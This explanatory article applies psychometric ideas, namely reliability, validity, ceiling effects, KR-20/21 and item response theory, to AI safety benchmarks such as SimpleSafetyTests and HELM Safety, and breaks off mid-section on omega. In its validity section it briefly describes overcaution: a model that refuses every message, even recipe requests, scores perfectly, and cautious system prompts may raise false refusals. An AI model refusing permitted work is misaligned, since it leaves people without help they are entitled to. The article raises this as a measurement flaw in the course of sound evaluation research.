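# Reliability and validity of AI safety evaluations when scores are near the maximum

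## What reliability and validity mean for a safety test

A safety evaluation of a language model tests whether the model behaves acceptably when it has an opportunity to do harm. In the most common kind, evaluators send the same harmful requests to several models, a human or another language model grades each reply as safe or unsafe, and the share of safe replies becomes the model's score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores now shape pre-deployment reviews, procurement guidelines and model cards, and that people rarely audit what those scores measure.

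Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has studied that question in human test-takers for over a century. Two of its concepts matter most here. Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is the degree to which the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* for using both to evaluate AI systems, but warned that a test built for humans may be neither reliable nor valid for a machine.

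### A test of 100 requests

For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 short English requests that almost any model ought to refuse, 20 in each of five areas of harm. They gave the requests to 15 models, once with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can place before a user's message) and once with one urging caution. Three trained annotators labelled every reply safe or unsafe, and the majority label was final. The scores below come from the runs without a system prompt.

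Each request, scored for one model, is an item. Put the models in rows and the items in columns, write 1 where a model passed and 0 where it failed, and the result is a response matrix, in this case 15 rows by 100 columns. The average of a row is that model's pass rate. The average of a column is the share of models that passed that item. Six of the 15 rows look like this once the columns for each harm area have been averaged:

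| Model | Child abuse | Illegal items | Physical harm | Scams and fraud | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Command | 80% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Zephyr-β | 70% | 70% | 65% | 45% | 70% | 64% |
| Flan-T5 | 60% | 60% | 55% | 80% | 60% | 63% |
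| Dolly v2 | 30% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 31% |

The mean pass rate across all 15 models is 75%. Variance measures the spread around that mean. It is the sum of the squared distances between each model's pass rate and the mean, divided by 14 rather than 15, as is usual for a sample. The variance is about 575 squared percentage points, and its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is 24 points. A pool like this is easy to analyze psychometrically because the models differ a great deal and the test detects those differences.

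Without the eight weakest models, the remaining seven have pass rates of 100, 100, 99, 99, 98, 91 and 90%, with a mean of 96.7% and an SD of 4.3 points. This distribution has negative skew, meaning that most scores are high and a tail of lower ones pulls the mean below the median of 99%. It also shows a ceiling effect, meaning that scores cluster at or near the maximum and the test cannot measure differences above that point. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 both passed everything. One of them might resist subtler requests much better than the other, but this test cannot show that difference because neither can score above 100%.

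### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

If the same team had repeated the exercise with 100 new requests of the same kind, few of the weaker models would have scored exactly the same. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the procedure, and the investigator decides what counts as a repetition. The name misleads people because a model's true score on SimpleSafetyTests is its long-run average on tests like SimpleSafetyTests, which is not the same as how safe the model is.

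If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up to the observed variance, and reliability is the true-score share of it:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A value of 1 means that every difference between models is real, and a value of 0 means that all of it is noise. Multiply the observed variance by (1 − reliability) and what remains is the error variance. Its square root is the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one score:

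SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives an example in which scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The observed variance is 25 and a tenth of it is error, so the standard error of measurement (SEM) is √2.5, or about 1.6 points. Two SEMs on either side of a model's score is about 3.2 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

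Lee and Harris describe reliability coefficients as sensitive to the group of test-takers and the SEM as relatively insensitive to it. However, the SEM is an average over models whose errors differ in size. If each reply is an independent draw, the pass rate on 100 items has an SD of 5 points for a model that fails half of all such requests and 1 point for a model that fails one in a hundred. Psychometricians call the error at a given true score the conditional standard error of measurement, and Lee and Harris think their field has paid it too little attention.

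### Agreement between items, runs and graders

A safety test can be repeated with new items, with a new run of the same items, or with a new grader reading the same replies. Evaluators have to choose which of these to count as a repetition, because a reliability coefficient for one doesn't predict the coefficients for the other two.

Reliability across new items depends on whether different items give consistent results about which models are safer. Zephyr-β and Flan-T5 have almost the same overall pass rate, 64% and 63%. Zephyr-β is ten points ahead in four of the five harm areas, but Flan-T5 is 35 points ahead on scams and fraud, so a test made only of fraud requests would reverse their order. Cronbach's alpha and its pass/fail version, KR-20, estimate this consistency from a single run. Adding items raises reliability considerably. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, a single graded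 response had a reliability of about 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of K comparable items as Kρ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one item, so 100 items would have a reliability of 0.91.

Scores can also change between runs, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and may refuse a request today but answer it tomorrow. Evaluators can check how consistent the scores are by running the test twice and correlating the results. Vidgen and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, request and system-prompt setting, so their data contain no evidence on this point. Without more runs, it is also impossible to distinguish a model's lasting weakness on a particular request from an unlucky draw.

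Vidgen and colleagues checked one source of error, the graders. All three annotators agreed on 2,750 of the 3,000 replies, or 92%. Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance given how often each label occurs, was 0.83. This is good evidence that the labels were consistent, but it doesn't show whether the models would reply the same way on another day.

Investigators can easily report the wrong reliability coefficient. Lee and Harris describe one who cares about consistency across both items and testing occasions but reports alpha from a single sitting. Alpha leaves out the variation between occasions, so it will probably understate the error and overstate the reliability. The remedy also depends on the source of the noise, since adding items does not reduce disagreement between graders.

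### Two kinds of correlation

Many of these estimates are correlations. The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations, which gives a number from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A single extreme pair can change it greatly.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same calculation to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Because ranks don't show how far apart the models are, extreme scores distort the result less, but a trivial gap counts as much as a large one.

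*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used Spearman's rank correlation to compare its own model scores with those published by HELM, a public suite of language-model benchmarks. The mean correlation was 0.74 for the ten shared benchmarks that the study kept and 0.25 for the four that it excluded. The difference is probably real, but only three models appeared in both sets of results. With three models and no ties, the coefficient can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so the second decimal place of these means tells us little.

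### Validity

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced by the American Educational Research Association and other bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, nobody can validate a test once and for all, because the same score may support one interpretation but not another. Claude 2.1's perfect score is good evidence that it refuses blunt requests of this kind, but poor evidence that it is safe to deploy. Vidgen and colleagues themselves caution that a lack of unsafe replies shows only that the test found no risks.

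One common piece of evidence for validity is a validity coefficient, a correlation between the test score and some other measure. For example, an evaluator might correlate models' pass rates with the number of successful attacks that human testers later mounted against them. A strong negative correlation would support reading the score as a measure of resistance to attack. It would not be enough to prove that reading, because both measures could depend on something else, such as model size.

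A test can be highly reliable and still be invalid for its purpose. A model that refuses every message, including requests for recipes, scores 100% on every run, with every set of harmful requests and every competent grader, but this is no evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues note that a cautious system prompt may increase false refusals, which their test does not measure. Similarly, a grader that counts any reply opening with an apology as a refusal will miss dangerous instructions that follow the apology. It will still give the same reply the same verdict every time, and two graders with this flaw will agree with each other.

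Reliability statistics cannot catch errors like these, because they detect only errors that vary from one repetition to the next. Lee and Harris explain that when systematic bias in estimates of proficiency enters a reliability coefficient, it counts as true-score variance and so even increases reliability. For example, a grader who is more lenient towards some models than others would consistently make those models look safer than they are.

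### Item response theory

A pass rate treats all items alike. Item response theory (IRT) instead models the chance that a particular model passes a particular item. Its two-parameter form is

P(pass) = logistic(a(θ − b))

where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Ability, θ, is the model's underlying level on whatever the items measure. For a safety test that is a tendency to respond safely, and has nothing to do with how capable the model is. Difficulty, b, is the level of θ at which a model has an even chance of passing the item. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ moves past that level.

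Suppose an easy item has b = −2 and a = 1.5. A model at θ = −2 passes it half the time. A model at θ = 0 passes with probability 0.95, and a considerably safer model at θ = 1 passes with probability 0.99. With a = 0.5, the last two probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.82, because the probability of passing a weakly discriminating item changes only slowly with ability.

The formula assumes that one tendency underlies all the responses. Stewart and colleagues tested this assumption using the responses of 81 AI models to HarmBench, a set of about 400 harmful requests. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better. The best IRT model with a single ability reached 0.322. One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reached 0.258. Two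 AI models with the same HarmBench score may therefore differ in which kinds of requests they refuse, and reading the score as one general willingness to refuse goes beyond the evidence. This is a finding about validity that a reliability coefficient would not have revealed.

### Coefficients made for ranking

Lee and Harris recount that classical test theory began in the early twentieth century with the study of individual differences. Its coefficients are higher when a test distinguishes better between test-takers, so an exam on which everyone gets full marks fails by that standard.

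Perfect scores on a safety test may mean success. If developers want no model to explain how to build a bomb, they hope for a response matrix full of 1s. The observed variance of such a matrix is zero, so reliability becomes zero divided by zero, and the correlation between pass rates and any other measure is undefined. Educational testers had a similar problem with criterion-referenced tests, which compare each test-taker with a fixed standard instead of with other test-takers. According to *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, Popham and Husek pointed out in 1969 that much of traditional psychometric theory did not work well for these tests. *Reliability of test scores and decisions* reviews later research, which turned from the ranking of scores to the quality of pass/fail decisions based on them.

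AI evaluators now regularly see scores near the maximum. Stewart and colleagues found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three widely used sets of harmful requests, including SimpleSafetyTests. A matrix full of 1s could mean that the models are all safe, that the requests are too crude to draw a harmful reply from any current model, or that the grader misses bad replies. The coefficients are undefined in all three cases, so evaluators can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

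## How to recognise a ceiling before computing anything

An evaluator can find a ceiling by looking at the response matrix, before choosing any coefficient. Five checks, done in order, are usually enough. The example for each is the seven strongest models on SimpleSafetyTests, which had pass rates of 100, 100, 99, 99, 98, 91 and 90%.

### Five checks on the response matrix

The first step is to plot the scores, with one dot for each model. Five of the seven dots are between 98 and 100%, and the other two are near 90%. The mean of 96.7% doesn't show this split, since seven models that all scored 97% would have nearly the same mean. In *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, Ho and Yu likewise used plots of educational test scores to argue for statistics beyond skewness and kurtosis, the usual measures of a distribution's asymmetry and the weight of its tails.

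The next step is to count each model's failures, because pass rates of 99% and 90% look close even though they mean one and ten failures per 100 responses. The seven models failed 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 9 and 10 times, for a total of 23 failures in 700 responses. The two weakest models account for 19 of these, so any statistic based on differences between the models will depend mostly on those two.

The next step is to count the items that every model passed. There were only 23 failures, so at least 77 of the 100 requests got a safe reply from all seven models. These items raise every model's pass rate but can't help rank the models. *Development of a spatial skills test for 4th grade primary school students* reports an item that every child answered correctly. The paper notes that the item's power to discriminate could be low, and in that sample it was zero.

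Some analysts delete such items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, looked for small subsets of safety items that would rank models as the full benchmarks do, and discarded any item with a variance of 0.01 or less. For a pass/fail item, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass. With 77 models, a single failure gives a variance of 0.013, so this filter removes only items on which all the models got the same result. Removing them is sensible for ranking but would distort a pass rate. If exactly 77 of the SimpleSafetyTests requests were unanimous passes, deleting them would cut the seven models' mean pass rate from 96.7% to 85.7%.

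The fourth check is the share of models at the maximum, which here is two of seven, or 29%. Hardly any model gets every item right on a long test, so it helps to also count the models in a band near the top. *Advancing Balance Assessment in Stroke Rehabilitation* reports this kind of count for patients, with over 20% scoring in the top tenth of the scale on most conventional balance tests. All seven models in the example would fall in that band.

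The last check is to look at the skewness alongside the median and quartiles. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For the seven models it is −0.9, with a median of 99% and quartiles of 94.5% and 99.5% (quartiles vary slightly between software packages). Lord (1954) examined 48 aptitude and achievement tests in *A Survey of Actual Test-Score Distributions With Respect to Skewness and Kurtosis* and found that the easier ones tended to have negatively skewed scores. A negative value is therefore a reasonable hint of a ceiling, but not proof of one.

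Skewness is an unreliable sign of a ceiling. If 19 of 20 models score 99%, the skewness is −4.1 whether the last model scores 98% or 31%, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If ten models score 100% and ten score 99%, the skewness is zero, although the ceiling is obvious. In all these examples, the median and both quartiles are at 99% or higher, which reveals the ceiling. A plot of the scores shows how far the last model is behind the others.

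### The 15% rule

A rule of thumb from health research is that a questionnaire has a ceiling effect when more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score (Terwee et al., 2007, *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires*). Terwee and colleagues based their criteria on existing guidelines and consensus within their own research group, and wrote that broad consensus had yet to be reached. The 15% threshold is a convention, so there is no difference in kind between 14% and 16%.

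The rule is reasonable, since 15% is a lot of people to be unable to distinguish. In *The Swedish RAND-36*, a survey of general health, 64.2% of respondents had the maximum score on the scale for how far emotional problems limit daily activities. No analysis of that scale can rank those respondents against each other. Passing the 15% mark is a good reason to look more closely at a test, but it doesn't show that a reliability coefficient has become useless or explain why the scores are high.

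The rule also works badly for single items. The Swedish researchers applied a 15% threshold to whole scales but a 50% threshold to single items. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* kept the 15% threshold, and all 22 of its satisfaction items exceeded it, with about half the respondents choosing the top answer. On a pass/fail item the top score is a pass, so any item that more than 15% of models pass would count as having a ceiling, even if 80% of them fail it.

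The 15% rule has two further problems when applied to AI evaluations. First, model pools are small and somewhat arbitrary. In the full SimpleSafetyTests pool, two of 15 models had perfect scores, which is 13% and within the limit. Among the seven strongest models, those two make up 29%, although neither the test nor the replies have changed. Second, the result depends on test length. If every model failed one request in a hundred, independently each time, we would expect about 82% of them to get a perfect score on 20 items, 37% on 100 items and almost none on 1,000. An evaluator who uses the rule should therefore report the number of models and items with it, and apply it only to total scores.

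### Ceilings in HELM Safety

Stewart and colleagues looked for ceilings in version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines five safety datasets. They analysed 81 of its 87 models because the other six lacked complete item-level data. Four of the five datasets contain requests that a model should refuse. Spagliardi and colleagues took scores for four of their six benchmarks from the same leaderboard and tested models themselves on the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP. A dash in the table means the study did not cover that dataset.

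| Dataset | Mean pass rate, 81 models (Stewart and colleagues) | Models scoring 95–100% (Spagliardi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 92–94% | 67 of 77 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 92–94% | some of 77 |
| XSTest, harmful requests only | 92–94% | – |
| HarmBench | 67% | 19 of 77 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | – | 0 of 82 |
| SafetyBench | – | 0 of 29 |
| WMDP, biology questions | – | 0 of 29 |

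Ceilings are common in sets of plainly harmful requests, but not every safety test has one. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts across 314 categories of risk. SafetyBench and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, and on WMDP a correct answer counts as unsafe because the knowledge could help someone make a biological weapon.

The row for Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people, shows why the mean alone is not enough to recognise a ceiling. If 67 of 77 models score above 95%, the median must be above 95%, yet the mean in the other study is at most 94%. The two pools of models are not identical, but they come from the same leaderboard, and a small group of models with much lower scores probably explains the difference. The bottom ten would have to average less than 87% to bring the mean of 77 models down to 94%.

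HarmBench has no ceiling for the pool as a whole, but some groups of models are much closer to one. Stewart and colleagues report mean pass rates of 89% for 11 Anthropic models, 87% for 21 OpenAI models and 51% for 33 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The 49 models from all other developers average about 53%. The pool also spans several generations, from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Scores for current frontier models alone would probably cluster nearer the maximum than the pool's mean of 67% suggests.

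### How the scoring rule moves the ceiling

A pass rate also depends on what counts as a pass. In HELM Safety, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each reply on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages their ratings into a score with a maximum of 1. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both models gave it the top rating, for an average of exactly 1.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Imagine that a model gives 100 replies. Both graders give 70 of them the top rating. For another 20, one grader gives the top rating and the other gives the second-highest. Both give the second-highest rating to 6 replies and the lowest to the remaining 4. The same replies then produce any of these results:

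| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Both graders must give the top rating | 70% |
| At least one grader must give the top rating | 90% |
| Average of the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 92% |
| Both graders must give one of the top two ratings | 96% |

An evaluator using the last rule would report a model near the ceiling, while one using the first would report plenty of room to improve. They define failure differently, and neither has made an error. The strict rule counts a refusal with one slightly unwise sentence as the same failure as a full set of instructions. The most lenient rule would hide a model's decline from excellent replies to good ones.

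For HarmBench, 67% is therefore a lower bound. It counts only replies with perfect ratings, whereas HELM averages all the ratings, and that average can't be lower than the share of perfect ones. The three saturated datasets reached 92–94% even under the strict rule, and a softer rule could only move them closer to 100%.

The scoring rules do not fully explain why one study has a mean of 67% on HarmBench while the other has 19 models at 95% or above. Spagliardi and colleagues also counted a reply as safe only if it received the highest safety category, but they refer to "the judge" in the singular and don't say how they combined the two graders' ratings. If they required a top rating from both graders, the two studies used the same rule. If they used one grader's rating, or accepted a top rating from either, their pass rates would be at least as high as under the unanimous rule, and possibly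 much higher.

Even with identical rules, the two results could both be true, because one is an average over the whole pool and the other is a count of models at the top. If the 77 models also had a mean of 67%, with 19 of them between 95 and 100%, the other 58 would average about 57%, which is plausible given the 51% for open-weight models. The difference in pool size matters little. If the 77 models were all among the 81, removing the other four could have raised the mean by at most about 4 points. The most likely explanation is therefore that HarmBench scores are widely spread, though a softer scoring rule may also have contributed.

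### Three causes of a high score

Once the checks have shown a ceiling, the evaluator needs to find out whether the requests were easy, the grader was lenient, or the model really does not show the harmful behaviour. More than one can be true.

One way to test whether the requests are too easy is to change them while keeping the models and the grader the same. HELM Safety provides a rough version of this test. Its 81 models, rated by the same two graders under the same strict rule, passed 92–94% of the requests in each of three datasets but only 67% of those in HarmBench. The models still comply with some harmful requests, so the high scores must be partly due to the choice of requests.

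HarmBench's mean pass rate would be below those of all three saturated datasets even without the items that ask for copyrighted text. These make up 100 of the 398 items in the analysis (two of the original 400 dropped out), and Stewart and colleagues argue that success on them depends mostly on what a model has memorised. If every model had failed every copyright item, the mean pass rate on the remaining items would be about 90%. The true figure must be lower because models surely passed some copyright items. The stroke researchers made a similar comparison with a different kind of measurement. When they scored balance with body-worn motion sensors, fewer than 4% of patients reached the top tenth of the scale. That points to a limit in the conventional tests, though the sensors may also measure a somewhat different aspect of balance.

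To test for a lenient grader, the evaluator can do the opposite and change the grading while keeping the replies fixed. Independent experts can reread replies that passed, or the evaluator can add replies known to be unsafe and count how many the grader catches. If the pass rate drops on the same replies, some of the ceiling came from the grader. Harder requests alone won't reveal this, because a grader that misses harmful content may also miss it in the new replies. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their data inherit any biases of the two language models that graded them, and they did not check the results against HarmBench's original classifier. Their strict threshold guards against leniency only when at least one of the graders detects a problem.

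It also helps to include a model already known to be unsafe. Dolly v2 passed only 31% of SimpleSafetyTests, which shows that the requests can elicit unsafe replies and that the annotators could recognise those replies. If such a model also scored 99%, something would be wrong with the requests or the grading. Even when it fails, however, safer models might still respond unsafely to subtler requests that the test doesn't contain.

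Real absence of the behaviour is the hardest explanation to establish, because it predicts only that further attempts to elicit the behaviour will also fail. The evidence for it is stronger when people trying to make the model fail have written several kinds of harder request, none has produced a failure, and the grader has detected failures planted to test it.

Stewart and colleagues note that a saturated test may still measure weaker models well. *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population* reports the same pattern in people. In most of the seventeen countries studied, the top quarter of respondents scored at or near the maximum of 100, but the researchers found that the score was still sensitive for people with low health literacy. A developer who has just fine-tuned a small open-weight model could likewise use SimpleSafetyTests to check that the model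 has kept its basic refusals.

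## Why reliability coefficients fall near the maximum

A reliability coefficient compares the differences between models with the noise in their scores. When nearly every response is safe, both shrink, but the differences shrink faster. The coefficient therefore falls even though each score becomes more precise.

### Alpha, KR-20 and KR-21

For a test of k items, Cronbach's alpha is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ s²)

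where s² is the variance of the models' total scores. If the items had nothing in common, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. If models that fail one item also tend to fail others, the totals spread out further than that and alpha rises. With p(1 − p) as the variance of each pass/fail item, alpha becomes KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson.

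Their next formula, KR-21, needs only the number of items, the mean score M and the variance:

KR-21 = k/(k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M)/(k s²)]

This version assumes that all the items are equally difficult. In that case, M(k − M)/k is the variance that chance alone would produce if every model had the same true pass rate. KR-21 is useful for checking other people's results, because anyone can compute it from a published mean and SD. Here it is for three tests of 100 items, with the standard error of measurement (SEM):

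| Mean | SD | Variance from chance | KR-21 | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 15 | 22.1 | 0.91 | 4.5 points |
| 98 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.52 | 1.4 points |
| 98 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.4 points |

The first test has the noisiest scores, but it has by far the highest reliability coefficient because the models' scores differ so much. A typical error of 4.5 points has little effect on a ranking when scores range from 40 to 90.

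In the third test, chance accounts for the whole spread in scores. Imagine 20 models that each fail 2% of requests of this kind. Over 100 independent tries, their scores would have an SD of about 1.4 points. On average, two or three of them would get a perfect score and one would score 95 or lower. A leaderboard would rank them from first to last although they all have the same failure rate. A KR-21 of zero is therefore correct as a measure of whether the scores can rank the models.

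The coefficient is also unstable in a pool this small. If 20 models are identical, the SD of their scores will usually be between about 1 and 1.8 points, which gives a KR-21 between about −1 and 0.4. A KR-21 of 0.4 from 20 models averaging 98% is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

Reliability is a share of variance, so its true value can't be negative. A negative KR-21 means that the scores vary less than they would by chance if all items were equally difficult. This can happen by luck or because the items differ in difficulty. Suppose every model passes 96 of the 100 items and half the models pass each of the other four. The mean is again 98, but the item variances add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1 instead of the 1.96 that equal difficulty would give. If the totals have an SD of 1.2, KR-21 is −0.36 and KR-20 is 0.31. KR-21 treats differences in difficulty as noise, so it is never higher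 than KR-20. Safety tests near the ceiling often have many items that every model passes and a few that some models fail, so evaluators who have the response matrix should use KR-20.

Deleting the 96 unanimous items raises KR-20 from 0.31 to 0.41, although every difference between models stays the same. Only the factor k/(k − 1) changes, from 100/99 to 4/3. Both values can be right, because KR-20 is alpha for items scored right or wrong, and alpha is a lower bound on reliability as long as the errors on different items are unrelated. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend alpha on this ground, arguing that a lower bound is useful for judging the quality of a product such as a test score. The argument is strongest when alpha is high. An alpha of 0.95 guarantees good reliability (apart from sampling error), but with an alpha of 0.31 the true value could be 0.31 or considerably higher.

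### Why differences shrink faster than noise

Suppose all the items are equally difficult and a model's ability θ is the log-odds of its true pass rate P, so that θ = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)). Let σ² be the variance of θ across the pool of models. A one-unit increase in θ divides a model's odds of failing by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale, but it raises the pass rate much less near the maximum. For example, it raises a pass rate of 50% to 73%, but a pass rate of 98% only to 99.3%.

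The slope of the curve that turns θ into P is P(1 − P). A small spread in ability therefore becomes a spread in pass rates P(1 − P) times as large, and squaring this gives the variance:

true-score variance ≈ [P(1 − P)]² σ²

The observed score is the average of k pass/fail results, so chance adds

error variance = P(1 − P)/k

As P approaches 1, P(1 − P) approaches zero. The error variance shrinks in proportion to P(1 − P), while the true-score variance shrinks in proportion to its square. Halving P(1 − P) halves the error variance but cuts the true-score variance to a quarter. Dividing the true-score variance by the sum of the two gives

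reliability ≈ kP(1 − P)σ² ÷ (kP(1 − P)σ² + 1)

The next table applies this to 100 items with σ² = 1.

| Pass rate of the average model | True SD | Error SD | Reliability from the formula | Reliability computed numerically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points | 5 points | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 98% | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 99.8% | 0.2 points | 0.45 points | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The formula treats the curve as a straight line over the range of the pool. The last column instead averages over a normal distribution of abilities. The formula underestimates the coefficient near the maximum because, with σ² = 1, a few models fail much more often than the average one and widen the spread of the scores. The coefficient still falls, but somewhat closer to the maximum than the formula predicts, and by then it depends heavily on the weakest models.

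The formula also implies that a test needs enough failures to rank models reliably near the top. When P is close to 1, kP(1 − P) is almost the same as k(1 − P), the average number of failures per model. With σ² = 1, one failure per model gives a reliability of about 0.5, and nine failures give about 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 items at a pass rate of 50%, about 460 at 98% and about 4,500 at 99.8%. Using harder items often takes less effort than adding enough items to get the same number of failures.

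### The same test with different pools

SimpleSafetyTests shows the fall in real data. KR-21 for three versions of its model pool is:

| Models | Mean | SD | KR-21 | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 75% | 24 points | 0.98 | 3.6 points |
| Seven strongest | 96.7% | 4.3 points | 0.84 | 1.7 points |
| Five strongest | 99.2% | 0.8 points | −0.14 | 0.9 points |

The requests, replies and labels are identical in all three rows. Someone who evaluates 15 assorted models could report excellent reliability, while someone who evaluates only the best five would have to report none. Psychometricians call this range restriction. It is a reason to treat reliability as a property of a test and a pool of models together, and to distrust any statement that a benchmark "has a reliability of 0.98". An unchanged test can also lose its reliability over time because developers stop releasing weak models.

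Psychometrics has a standard formula for predicting the reliability in a narrower group. It assumes that the SEM stays the same and only the spread changes:

new reliability = 1 − old variance × (1 − old reliability) ÷ new variance

For the seven strongest models, it predicts 0.29, far below the 0.84 in the table. It assumes that the SEM stays constant, but the SEM more than halves when the weak models are removed. Evaluators should therefore recompute the coefficient for the pool they care about instead of adjusting someone else's.

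A high coefficient for a mixed pool can hide the same problem. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark can have a high overall alpha and still be unreliable for the models that matter most. Its textbook defines a conditional reliability, which is the reliability at one particular ability:

conditional reliability = 1 − 1/(Iσ²)

The test information, I, is the sum of P(1 − P) over all items, where P is the probability that a model of a given ability passes the item. With 100 equally difficult items, I is 100 × P(1 − P). As a model's ability rises above the difficulty of every item, P approaches 1 on all of them, so the information approaches zero and the conditional reliability falls sharply.

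With σ² = 1, this textbook formula gives 0.96 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.49 at 98% and −4.0 at 99.8%. On the log-odds scale, the error variance of an estimated ability is about 1/I. The formula divides this by σ², the variance of the true abilities, so the result is negative whenever Iσ² is less than 1. The estimated abilities also contain error, so their variance is larger, at σ² + 1/I. Dividing by that instead gives the formula derived above, Iσ² ÷ (Iσ² + 1), which stays between 0 and 1. The two formulas nearly agree when information is high. A value of −4.0 means that the error in a model's estimated ability is larger than the spread of abilities in the pool, and it is not useful as a reliability.

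The first test in this section had a mean of 67, an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.91. Two of the models in that pool could have true pass rates of 98% and 99%. The worse one would fail twice as often as the better one, which could matter a great deal to a developer choosing between them. On this test, the better model would score higher about 61% of the time, tie about 21% of the time and score lower about 18% of the time. A reader could not tell this from the overall reliability of 0.91.

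### Low variance and skewed shape

A ceiling usually both lowers the variance of scores and skews them, but reliability depends directly only on variance. It is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance, so two pools of models with the same true-score variance and the same error variance have the same reliability, even if one has a symmetrical distribution of total scores and the other has a long tail. Variance and skew can't be separated this way for a single pass/fail item, because the pass rate determines both. An item that 98% of models pass has a variance of 0.02 and a skewness of −6.9.

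Simulations can hold reliability fixed and vary only the shape of the true-score distribution. In simulated ten-item tests with a true reliability of 0.8 and 30 test-takers, alpha averages 0.77 when true scores are normally distributed or have a skewness of about 1, but 0.70 when their distribution has heavy tails. With heavy tails, alpha varies widely between small samples because a sample may contain one of the rare extreme scorers or miss them all. With 1,000 test-takers, the average is within 0.02 of the true reliability for all three shapes. Skewed true scores are therefore a minor problem, and extreme ones are a problem mainly in small pools of test-takers, which are what AI evaluators usually have.

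Skewed items lower alpha more than skewed true scores do. Greer, Dunlap and colleagues (2006), in *Skew and Internal Consistency*, compared alphas from normal variables with alphas from skewed ones, including skewed rating scales. Skew lowered the average correlation between items and produced small decreases in alpha. The decreases were largest when the skew was strong, the items were weakly correlated and skewed in different directions, and the test had few items. Saturated safety tests have very strong skew and weak correlations, but they also tend to have many items that are all skewed in the same direction. The findings therefore don't show how much alpha would fall for such a test.

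Other simulations show larger losses. When six normally distributed items whose total has a reliability of 0.73 are all reshaped to have a skewness of about 1, alpha comes out about 0.13 too low. With twelve items and a starting reliability of 0.85, the shortfall is about 0.09. Increasing the sample from 250 to 1,000 test-takers hardly reduces it, which suggests that it is not an estimation error. Reshaping the items probably weakens the correlations between them. The reshaped test really is less reliable than the original, but alpha is still being compared with the original test's reliability.

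Olvera Astivia, Kroc and Zumbo (2020), in *The Role of Item Distributions on Reliability Estimation*, call the simulation results on this subject contradictory and look for a mathematical explanation. They use the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which give the highest and lowest possible correlation between two variables with given distributions. These limits can be severe for pass/fail items. Suppose 99% of models pass one item, 90% pass another, and every model that fails the easier item also fails the harder one. This is the closest match possible at those pass rates, yet the correlation between the items is only 0.30. Alpha depends on these correlations, so the bounds limit alpha too.

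When scores on a safety test are near the maximum, the loss of variance is therefore the main cause of a low reliability coefficient. The shape of the item score distributions lowers the coefficient further by limiting how strongly items can correlate. Transforming the total scores to look more normal would fix neither problem, because a transformation can't separate two models that both scored 100%.

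### Omega and ordinal alpha

Alpha equals the reliability only if every item reflects the common tendency equally strongly. McDonald's omega relaxes this. It comes from a factor model in which each item has a loading λ, which measures how strongly the item reflects the tendency, and an error variance ψ. With the variance of the tendency set to 1,

omega = (Σλ)² ÷ ((Σλ)² + Σψ)

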